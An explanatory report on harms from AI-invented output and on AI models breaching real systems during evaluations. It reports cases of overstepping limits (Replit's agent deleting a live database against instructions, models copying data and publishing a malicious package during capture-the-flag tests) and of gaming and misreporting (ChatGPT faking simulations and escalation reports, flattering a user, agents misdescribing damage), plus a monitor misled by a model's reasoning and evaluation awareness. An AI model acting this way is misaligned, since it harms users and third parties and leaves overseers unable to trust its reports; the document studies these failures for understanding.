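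A key that doesn't work may be invented, but it may also be a real key that its owner has cancelled, or a decoy. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (2021) describes "honeytokens", fake passwords or files that defenders place on real or decoy machines to warn them of a theft. A tool could fetch a file containing a fake password, and the model could report it accurately, so the log would show that the file exists even though the password is fake.

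Personal data calls for more caution, because an invented item can be valid by coincidence. If half of the phone numbers in a range are in use, a random number from that range will reach a real person half the time. Credit card numbers end in a check digit that catches typing mistakes, but one random number in ten has the right digit. A useful check is whether a phone number belongs to the person named in the output and, if so, whether that information was already public.

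Invented internal documents often mix true and false details in a similar way. A memo may name a company's real managers and products, which the model knows from public sources, so confirming these names adds little support for the rest of the memo. A detail that was not public at the time, and that the company later confirms, is much better evidence.

### Models' accounts of themselves

A model's statements about its own training or operation can also sound like leaks, since people expect it to have inside knowledge. But a model doesn't keep a list of the documents it was trained on, and it has no information about its developer's decisions unless somebody provides it.

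In March 2023 the AI researcher Kate Crawford asked Google's new chatbot, Bard, where its training data came from. Bard's answer included Gmail, according to Business Insider's *Google's new Bard chatbot told an AI expert it was trained using Gmail data* (2023). Information Age's *Google denies training its AI with your emails* quotes Bard's reference to "Google's internal data" from Search, Gmail and other products. Crawford said she assumed the answer was wrong, because otherwise Google would be crossing serious legal boundaries.

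Google's Workspace account replied on 21 March that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data" and would make mistakes. According to Tech Economy's *Bard not Trained on Gmail Data*, Google also posted and later deleted a second reply about private data that misspelled Bard's name. Google would have a reason to deny misusing private email, so its denial alone isn't conclusive. But Willison also concluded that Bard had not trained on Gmail, and offered arguments for readers who did not want to rely on Google's word. Bard's answer was poor evidence anyway, because Gmail is an obvious thing to put on a list of Google's data.

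According to *Sydney (Microsoft)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article, Bing Chat claimed on 15 February 2023 that it had spied on one of its developers, fallen in love with the developer and then committed murder. In another version that circulated, it claimed to have watched developers through their webcams. Microsoft's confirmation the day before covered only the chatbot's rules and the name Sydney, so it doesn't support these claims. Nobody reported a developer's murder, and there is no evidence that the chatbot had access to employees' cameras.

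Within about a week, the same chatbot had produced both its real rules and a false confession to spying. The rules were in its context, so it could copy them, but it could write the confession without any record of spying.

Grok's explanations of its suspension were easier to doubt because they contradicted each other. X, the social network that shares an owner with Grok's developer xAI, briefly suspended the chatbot's account on 11 August 2025. After the account came back, Grok told some users that it had been suspended for saying that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza. AFP's *Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) noted that X had given no official explanation.

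Grok gave other users different answers. BOOM's *Grok pulled offline then reappears* describes a post in French in which Grok blamed statistics about homicide and race, and one in Portuguese in which it suggested bugs or mass reports. In a reply quoted in NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X*, Grok said that it "was never suspended" and that a screenshot of the suspension was fake.

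X's press team did not immediately respond to The Hill. Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". His claim about Grok is believable, but neither remark explains what the error was.

One of Grok's explanations could still be correct. Grok can search posts on X, so it may have found users' guesses there and repeated them as fact. If so, Grok did not invent the explanations, but they were no more reliable than the guesses. Users who then posted Grok's answers on X would have given it more posts to find.

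## What happens when people act on invented output

Grok's contradictory explanations of its suspension probably did little more than confuse its users. Other people have lost files, weeks of work or their health after acting on false output from an AI system. In some cases the model made up the result of a program that never ran, and in others it gave a false account of what a program had done.

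### Allan Brooks and the simulations that worked

In May 2025 Allan Brooks, who ran a recruiting business in Ontario, Canada, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. ChatGPT went on to praise his idea that numbers can change over time and named it "chronoarithmics". Brooks later sued OpenAI. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), he kept wanting proof, and ChatGPT "ran simulations that worked, according to ChatGPT". The complaint gives only Brooks's side, but it quotes many of the messages.

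ChatGPT told Brooks that the theory could break the encryption that protects payments and private communications. He asked whether it was "stuck in some role playing loop". ChatGPT denied it, told him he had "cracked 1024-bit keys", and assured him his code would still work outside the chat.

It is unclear how much of this actually ran on a computer. ChatGPT could run code in a sandbox by then, and the same message mentions Brooks fixing program errors on Windows, so he may have run some code himself. But a program can run without errors and still prove nothing, such as by "cracking" a key that it made easy to guess. Determining whether a simulation was invented or was real but worthless would require the program and its output, and the quoted messages about the simulations contain neither.

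Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Its answers were weak evidence because they came from the system whose claims he doubted, in a conversation already full of those claims. With ChatGPT's help, he wrote warnings to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other bodies. When they did not reply, ChatGPT told him that surveillance by a security agency was "now probable".

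He finally described the discoveries to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at close to zero. Gemini had not tested anything either, but its answer did not follow three weeks of messages agreeing with him.

By then Brooks had spent over 300 hours on ChatGPT in 21 days. He told CP24 (2025) that he had suffered extreme anxiety and paranoia, that the episode had ruined his career, and that he was on disability. The invented results can't account for all of this, because ChatGPT also flattered him constantly and encouraged his obsession, and he was eating and sleeping badly. Researchers are still unsure whether a chatbot can cause delusions in someone with no earlier vulnerability. Brooks was still pursuing the lawsuit when *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) profiled him in March.

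### The report that ChatGPT never filed

Once Brooks realized what had happened, he asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It said it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later told him that "multiple critical flags" had been submitted and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. It described more flags when he asked for proof.

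Steven Adler, a former safety researcher who worked at OpenAI for four years, studied the whole conversation, which ran to more than a million words. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that none of these claims was true. Adler understood that ChatGPT could not do this, but its output was so insistent that he wondered whether OpenAI had added the ability since he left. He asked the company, which confirmed that it had not.

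These messages are a very simple kind of simulated output, written as status updates from a reporting system. Adler's reaction is good evidence that they were convincing, since he knew far more about OpenAI's systems than any ordinary user and still had to ask.

Brooks also contacted OpenAI's support staff directly, a channel that didn't depend on the model. According to Adler, most of the replies were generic or beside the point, including advice on personalization settings. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. The statement does not address the false claims about reports.

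The complaint itself relies too heavily on ChatGPT's account of events. When Brooks confronted it, ChatGPT listed what he had been through, including skipped meals and calls to security agencies. Tech Justice Law Project argues that this list indicates OpenAI knew about his situation. But Brooks had told ChatGPT about his experiences as they happened, so the model could have taken the details from his messages, and the list does not show that anyone at the company had read them.

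### A database that Replit's agent called unrecoverable

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor and the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, an online service whose AI agent writes and runs software. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, but it deleted his live database. Tom's Hardware reported that the database held thousands of entries. Lemkin also received a false report about the damage.

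Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. Replit's rollback function returns a project to an earlier saved version. According to his posts, reproduced by LatestLY, the agent told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that rollback did not cover databases. Lemkin soon posted a correction: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

He could have found this out from Replit's documentation. The Stack quotes the quick-start guide, which describes a rollback that also reverses "any database changes". He understandably didn't look there first, because someone whose database has just disappeared would expect the product's own agent to be right about what the product can do.

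Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The two would have looked the same to him, and if he had accepted the answer, he might have abandoned data he could still recover.

The false claim also kept circulating after Lemkin corrected it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* describes him as having "no ability to roll back the changes", then reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, had said there were backups.

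Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. He also announced automatic separation of development and live databases, improvements to rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. These changes should make a similar deletion less likely and easier to reverse, but they would not stop the agent from giving a wrong answer about what rollback can do.

Lemkin seems to have lost no data permanently. Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes a Fast Company interview with Masad, according to which Replit recovered the data, but Fortune credits Lemkin with recovering it. The agent also misled Lemkin by faking data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025).

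Many reports repeated the agent's later statement that it had "panicked". That statement is no better as evidence of what happened than its statement about rollback. A model asked to explain a disaster tends to write what a guilty employee might write, and people have no particular reason to believe that explanation when the same model has already given them a false report.

### Files that Gemini CLI moved to nowhere

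In the same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, permanently lost files to Gemini CLI. The main facts are in the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*. Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new one. It correctly replied that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and offered to create the new folder and then move the files.

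The `mkdir` command that should have created the folder failed, but Gemini CLI continued as though it had worked. A made-up example in Linux commands shows why this is so destructive:

```
mv notes.txt ../archive
mv budget.txt ../archive
```

If a folder called `archive` exists, both files end up inside it. If it doesn't, the first command renames `notes.txt` to `archive`, and the second replaces that file with `budget.txt`. Neither command prints an error. Only the last file moved survives, and in Gupta's case all but one of the files were lost.

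Gupta or Gemini CLI could have listed the parent folder after the `mkdir` command, which would have revealed the problem while every file was still safe.

Gupta posted his account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, on the forum Hacker News as anuraag2601. One reader quoted the agent's apology, in which it admitted "gross incompetence" and wrote that its commands had "sent your files to an unknown location". If the database's description is right, the apology was wrong too, because the commands had overwritten the files and there was no location to search.

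Gemini CLI ran real commands but produced a wrong account of their effects, unlike the agents that invented weather and flight prices without running any tool. Google does not seem to have answered Gupta publicly.

### Invented crash logs at the curl project

Brooks, Lemkin and Gupta had asked for the output that misled them, but the developers of curl received theirs from strangers. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has up to 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) lists the rewards as $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one.

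In May 2025, a report claimed a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the system browsers use to fetch web pages. It included a demonstration program, a description of the test machine and a session from GDB, a tool programmers use to examine crashes. BugBoard's *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* preserves a copy, which gives a realistic GDB command and then lists findings such as an overwritten return address, a typical sign of a serious flaw.

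Stenberg (2026) later went through the report's claims in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*. The faulty function the report named did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the GDB session and its processor register values were made up. He told the audience he had still been inexperienced with such reports and had spent far too much time on this one.

The false crash log was effective because it looked like the result of work the sender had done. Curl's developers were in the best position to check it, since they could read their own code and run the demonstration, but doing so took them much longer than it took the sender to generate the report.

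Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report to curl's security team took three or four of its seven members between 30 minutes and three hours each, or roughly 1.5 to 12 hours in total. He counted eight bad reports in one week, which at that rate would have taken the team between 12 and 96 hours. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

He estimated that about 20 percent of the reports in the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", his term for worthless AI-generated submissions, and that only about 5 percent of all reports described a genuine vulnerability. By February 2026 his estimate for slop had risen to between 30 and 70 percent, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. These figures don't show how many reports contained invented crash logs. A report can be slop because it misunderstands real code, and people also send worthless reports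 without using AI.

Stenberg thinks many of the senders believed they had found a real flaw, because they had asked a chatbot for one and it had given them one. When the team asked a follow-up question, the sender would often paste it into the chatbot and send back the reply.

In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would require everyone submitting a report to state whether they had used AI, and would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In the same post, which Willison quotes, he complained that curl had never received a valid security report made with AI help. According to Brockmeier, people admitted to using AI in the first three or four reports and then stopped, and banned users could simply open new accounts.

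The project ended the bounty on 1 February 2026, partly because of the flood of bad reports. The program had worked well for years, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws. LWN's *Stenberg*, a news item about the decision, quotes him on the "serious mental toll" of the false reports. A few days later he posted that ending the payments might not make much difference.

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) writes that curl returned in March to HackerOne, the website where it had previously received reports, and that slop was no longer a problem. Curl was receiving twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all of them now involving AI, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back to about 15 or 16 percent. He does not mention bringing back the rewards.

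Stenberg, who posts as bagder, explained the improvement by saying "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". He is probably mostly right, because developers of more than two dozen other projects told him that they had seen the same trend, and they had not all just cancelled a bounty. But this was an informal poll, and ending the bounty may also have contributed, since it removed the reason to send speculative reports and came shortly before the improvement.

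In a later post, Stenberg described slop reports as "practically gone" since the spring. AI-assisted reports now often include a working demonstration that the team can run on its own machines, so it doesn't have to trust a pasted log. The remaining problem is the number of good reports, which had passed one a day. Stenberg announced that from 26 October 2026, people will have to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and only more serious ones will go privately through HackerOne.

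### Rules and features that companies never had

A company's chatbot can also invent facts about the company's own product. In April 2025 a user of Cursor, an AI programming tool, found that switching between computers logged him out. He wrote to customer support, and "Sam", an AI system, replied that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

Cursor had no such rule. *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025) reports that the user posted the answer on Reddit, where other customers announced they were cancelling. About three hours later, a Cursor representative replied that people could use several machines. The company had recently changed its login security and was investigating whether the change had caused the problem.

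Sam's answer was believable because it explained something the customer had seen and came from the place where he would normally check a rumor about Cursor's rules. The customers who cancelled had little reason to look further, and before the correction they would have had to reach a human employee to get a better answer from Cursor. Nobody has published the number of cancellations, so the cost to the company is unknown.

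A company may have to pay for its AI's errors. In February 2024 a Canadian small claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt after its chatbot wrongly told him that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. He paid over $1,600, when the reduced fare would have been about $760. Willison notes that a German ruling in 2026 also held Google liable for errors that its AI search summaries introduced.

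In 2025, Adrian Holovaty, the founder of the music-learning website Soundslice, noticed that people were trying to use the site's sheet music scanner on guitar tablature typed in plain text. Soundslice did not support this, but ChatGPT had been telling people that it did. The company decided to build the feature. Holovaty believed this was the first time a company had built a feature because ChatGPT was wrongly telling people it existed.

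The users lost a little time, and Soundslice spent time building a feature it had not planned. ChatGPT's statement then became true, and anyone who checks it today will find that the feature works. A later check therefore cannot always show whether a model made something up.

Some developers now deliberately add features that AI has invented. Steve Yegge, the creator of a task-tracking program called Beads, wrote in January 2026 that he watched which commands AI agents tried to use and added the ones that did not exist. He claims that nearly every guess an agent makes about Beads is now correct. This approach seems sensible for a program that mainly agents use, because adding a command takes little work, but it would be a poor way to set a refund policy.

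News organizations have made this mistake too. In May 2026 the New York Times corrected an article that attributed a remark to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The correction replaced it with words from a speech he had given. The quotation marks were misleading in the same way as the debugger session in the curl report, because both normally mean that someone copied the words from a real source.

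### Attackers misled by their own AI

Invented output can also frustrate criminals. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had used Claude to do much of the work in an espionage campaign. According to the company, Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work.

The attackers would have discovered this quickly, because a login either works or fails regardless of what the model claimed. They presumably wasted some time, which was good for everyone else. But as with a leaked key, a failed login does not by itself prove that Claude made up the password. Anthropic could check Claude's claims against its own records, but outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

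### Who could have checked

In each of these cases, somebody needed information from outside the model, and some could get it much more easily than others. Lemkin could read a manual. Gupta could look in a folder, but only between two commands that the agent ran in quick succession. Curl's developers had all the information they needed but lost hours using it. Cursor's customers had to wait for a human to correct the company's own support system. Brooks wrote to people but got little help.

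Checking with a second AI system helped Brooks, but it is not a reliable remedy. Gemini's answer helped because the claims were so extraordinary that general knowledge was enough to reject them. Without access to Replit, Gemini could not have determined whether Lemkin's database still existed.

### How often this happens

Published cases cannot show how often invented output harms people. They leave out everyone who acted on a false result and never found out, as well as the many people who noticed an error at once and had nothing to report. Dramatic cases also get more coverage. Incident databases have the same problems because they draw largely on the news.

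Reports of these incidents can add errors. *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) is an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It combines the accidental deletion of files with a separate security weakness that could let someone steal data, and says Google released urgent patches for "these AI-induced harms". A reader could easily conclude that Google had fixed the fault that destroyed Gupta's files, but the summary doesn't establish that. Anyone using the monitor to count incidents would also count two different problems as one.

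Court records are more reliable for individual cases, because a judge has usually confirmed the error. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of legal decisions about court filings that contained material invented by AI. Willison found 116 cases there on 25 May 2025 and 168 on 3 July. Part of this rapid increase may be due to judges and opposing lawyers checking more carefully. The database doesn't count all the filings in which people used AI, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate. An invented court case is usually easier to expose than an invented log, because anyone with access to legal records can look it up.

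The largest figure for people in long conversations comes from OpenAI, which estimates, as quoted by Santa Clara University, that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. The figure doesn't show how many of them became ill because of ChatGPT, and it doesn't measure whether ChatGPT invented a simulation or a report. At the low end, Nolan mentions an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people falling into delusions after long conversations with chatbots. The true number of cases like Brooks's could lie almost anywhere between the two.

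Curl's figures are the closest to a real rate, because Stenberg knows how many reports his project received. But they cover only one famous project that offered money, and they changed so much within a few months that a figure from 2025 would badly misrepresent the reports curl gets now. Stenberg's estimates also depend on someone having investigated each report, and people who ask a chatbot for a result rarely investigate it before using it. If Lemkin had not tried the rollback, his case would probably have entered the databases as a permanent loss of data.

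## Real systems taken for simulations, and simulated tests taken for real events

When Replit's agent told Jason Lemkin that his data was gone, he could try the rollback for himself. An AI agent that needs to know whether a machine is real has a harder job, because everything it can learn about the machine reaches it as text. Suppose an agent asks a web server for basic information (a made-up example):

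```
$ curl -sI http://shop.example
HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Server: nginx
```

An AI agent could receive the same reply from a real shop's server, a copy of the shop on a tester's isolated network, or a second language model standing in for the network. The agent can check the clock, the response times or the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, but the results also arrive as text, and testers try to make them realistic. The agent's knowledge can also mislead it, because that knowledge stops at the end of training. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 concluded that its surroundings must be staged, partly because the computers correctly showed the year as 2026.

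### Four models that attacked real organizations

That was one of several tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. It had begun its review a week earlier, after OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had accessed outside systems without permission.

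The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a practice network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the exercises. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it with access. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

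Anthropic at first explained the incidents as mainly an operational failure in which Claude attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed.

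| Model | How it described its target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Copied user data and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database |
| Unreleased research model | Simulated, until it recognized a real company | Entered one outside organization's systems, then stopped |
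| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information |

Only Mythos 5 and the research model described their surroundings as a simulation. The real company that Opus 4.7 attacked had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. Anthropic reran the model from various points in the recorded session and asked it about the company. Opus 4.7 said 89 percent of the time that the company was real, but claimed 75 percent of the time that it had permission to be there. It usually assumed the company had an arrangement with the organizers.

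Opus 4.7 was therefore wrong about what it was permitted to do, and a better way of telling real machines from simulated ones would not have helped. When Anthropic added further proof that the company was real, the model still acted against it in about 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent before. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read data. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

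### Whether Mythos 5 believed its own explanation

Mythos 5 published its package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Early in the run it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then concluded that the internet was simulated. When security companies' automatic scanners installed the package, it took them for actors the testers had scripted.

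To test this reasoning, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly treated a result as real in only about 1 percent of its actions. It described 72 percent of them as part of the simulation and ignored the question in the rest.

This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had not seen the earlier context, including the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access. That context gave the original model a reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

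Another experiment avoids this problem. Anthropic returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package and added evidence that the network was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent, but it continued about 45 percent of the time with or without the added evidence. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet reliably stopped it from using that route. In 22 percent of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

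The July explanation therefore gave too much weight to the belief in a simulation. If the belief had caused the attack, weakening it should have made the attack less common. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of a task. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of misleading anyone, although its tools for examining the model's internal activity found weak hints of unexpressed doubts.

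The research model investigated more, spending roughly 50,000 tokens on whether the system was real, and concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Some of its evidence supported this, such as implausibly fast replies. But it labeled only 31 percent of its observations as signs of a real system, while a separate copy labeled 66 percent that way.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat reassured that this model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognized a real company. When Anthropic later reran the model from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5 percent of the time. The original decision may have been luck, and a single run is not good evidence that newer models are more careful.

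These findings come from Anthropic, which made the models, and AI graders did much of the classification. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, with access to the transcripts and Anthropic's employees.

### Rules instead of claims

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, describes the new rules for resuming them. Testers must now check that an environment is isolated before each evaluation and state which systems the model may and may not use. They should also write limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access" because it still applies if someone has left a connection open, and it doesn't give the model false information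 to reason from.

However, a model can gradually stop following an instruction. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted systems into the recording of Mythos 5's session, the model stopped immediately 90 percent of the time. When the reminder came three model turns earlier, it stopped only 40 percent of the time. The original session had almost 1,900 actions, so a rule at the top of the prompt could easily lose its effect.

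Anthropic has therefore also added software that blocks attempts to leave a test environment before they run. It wants testers to confirm that each exercise can be solved, because models tend to look elsewhere when a target is broken. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally disabled its target, then tried to end the task but failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. When Anthropic reran the research model with a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target gone.

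A second AI system checking the transcripts may miss the mistake. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 session, it flagged only about 1 percent of the actions because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

### Incidents at other companies

In August Meta disclosed that one of its models had also reached real systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all compromised outside organizations during tests by Irregular, and that the companies blamed a misconfiguration. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) also puts Meta's case in this category, with a caveat about the sourcing.

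Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published later that month, traces all the disclosures since 30 July to one issue in a single test scenario. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real website, and internet access was on. This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 incident, and probably Meta's, but it can't fully explain Anthropic's incidents, which involved several scenarios.

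A shared misconfiguration doesn't show that the models reasoned alike. Irregular writes that models believed they were in simulated environments, but Anthropic later withdrew a similar claim about its own models. Google disclosed its case in September, after Irregular's statement, so the statement isn't evidence about what caused Google's case.

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had a different cause. The institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison quotes the institute as saying that it gave the agents internet access deliberately. OpenAI adds that the prompt identified the practice networks the agents could attack but did not explain how they could use the open internet. No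 one had told these agents that they were offline, which was the false statement in Anthropic's prompts.

### Tests with no machine behind them

Conversely, people can mistake a report of a simulated test for news of a real attack. In some tests, a second language model writes the tool results, so there is no machine to attack. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind from 2023, also used a language model to judge whether an agent had behaved safely. Gurram notes that its developers checked those judgments against human ones.

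Anthropic released a more elaborate system, Petri, in 2025. A researcher describes a situation, such as an employee asking an agent to repair a server. A model called the auditor then writes the system prompt, chooses the agent's tools and plays the employee. When the agent makes a tool call, the auditor writes the result. If the agent refuses or says that it seems to be in a test, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A grader, usually another model, scores the transcript.

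The transcript of a simulated test may describe a stolen password and a ruined server that never existed. But the agent did write the tool calls, so the transcript is evidence of what it tried to do in that situation. Researchers can use such tests to study behavior they could never allow on a real network.

Anthropic used its own, more complex version of Petri to build a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary Claude models it tested attacked the simulated website, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. The test provided useful evidence about the effects of training without affecting the real Hugging Face.

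The rates from such tests are hard to interpret. The auditor tries to provoke bad behavior, so Anthropic expects higher rates than a fixed environment would produce. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in a conversation, which creates several versions of it and complicates the counting.

A simulation also can't show that an attack would work. A simulated break-in may succeed only because the auditor accepts a step that a real computer would reject, much as the simulated household game accepted a command that the real game did not.

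### What the GPT-6 Astra result means

On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks tamper with software that other people's programs depend on. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the tests ran without OpenAI's usual filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests.

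No real software project suffered an attack in these runs, though a headline can easily suggest otherwise. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, about an earlier test by the same institute, explains only further down that the maintainers, the people who look after the software, were simulated too. Other models wrote all the tool results in that test. If the September test worked the same way, "completed" means that the simulated tool results showed success.

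The 29.2 percent figure applies to one kind of scenario, with the filters off, so it isn't the chance that Astra will attack someone when a customer asks for help with a program. The comparison with Sol is more informative, assuming that both models faced the same scenarios, but it doesn't show that Astra is more dangerous in general. In another set of simulated tasks that Socket describes, Astra received 34 flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior and Sol received 73.

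Dismissing the result because the test was simulated would also be wrong. The agents in the institute's July incident acted on the live internet, and Willison describes one of them attempting a supply-chain attack there. The September result is good evidence that Astra will sometimes write the commands for an attack nobody requested, but it doesn't establish how often Astra would do so on a real network.

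### Whether simulated behavior carries over

Anthropic can compare simulated and real behavior more directly because it has recordings of real incidents. It simulated an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted systems, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 percent and 33 percent.

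The simulation reproduced the behavior that had worried Anthropic most in the real incidents. But Anthropic designed it after the incidents, with that behavior in mind, so similar simulations might still miss failures that have not happened yet. Anthropic's tests before the release of Mythos 5 had shown no sign of anything so serious.

In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had concluded that something about the situation was fake. In 76 percent of the harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24 percent it accepted that the computers were real but believed the people were bots or actors. The environment and the people were simulated, so a model that harmed them might not have harmed real ones. The real incident with Mythos 5 suggests that this model would have, but there is no such incident for Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

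Gurram tested a milder form of misbehavior, in which models fabricate tool results. The rate of fabrication had varied widely between models in his main study. Four OpenAI models each did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, including a web search and a Python interpreter, for a total of 320 pairs of runs. The models gave a confident answer without any successful tool call in 13.8 percent of runs with simulated tools and 11.6 percent with real ones.

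Before the experiment, Gurram decided to treat the two conditions as equivalent if the difference was clearly smaller than 10 percentage points. That is a generous margin for a rate of about 13 percent, but the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference was well inside it, running from 5.3 points lower with real tools to 0.6 points higher.

GPT-4.1's results did not pass the same test on their own. Its rate was 23.8 percent with simulated tools and 15.0 percent with real ones, and the interval extended to a difference of almost 16 points. Chance may explain much of the difference. Across the four models, 33 pairs of runs had different outcomes, and in 23 of these the runs diverged when the model decided whether to call a tool, before it could have received a real or simulated result.

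The pilot is reassuring for studies like Gurram's own, but it is weak evidence about the Anthropic incidents. A fabrication in the pilot involved no successful tool call, so there was no output for the model to judge as real or fake. Mythos 5, by contrast, had received hundreds of results from the real internet and still called it simulated.

### How well models recognize tests

METR (2026) uses the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI system detecting that it is being evaluated. A model that detects a test may behave differently during it. OpenAI cites its findings on evaluation awareness as one reason to be cautious about Astra's good results in alignment tests.

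To measure how well a model distinguishes tests from real situations, researchers need to know how it responds to both. A model that called everything a simulation would recognize every test but misjudge every real network, much like the students in the wallet experiment who suspected whichever machine they were given.

In 2026, Anthropic asked nine models whether the systems in the incident recordings were real, using the moments just before a harmful action. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that they were real about 65 percent of the time on the recordings of Mythos 5 and about 79 percent of the time on those of the research model. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 did so between 0 and about 22 percent of the time.

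This looks like a large improvement, but Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than Mythos 5 to call the simulated exercise a simulation. The published figures don't show whether it is better at telling real systems from simulated ones or just less inclined to suspect a test. The second would also be good for safety, since a model that mistakes a test for reality does no damage.

Anthropic also compared its models from 2025 and 2026 on a related weakness, the tendency to argue away evidence or rules that block a task. It ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and had another model score the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The models from 2025, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had median scores between about 5 and 7. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 both had a median of 1. The test also covers other excuses, so it only indirectly measures whether a model can recognize a real system.

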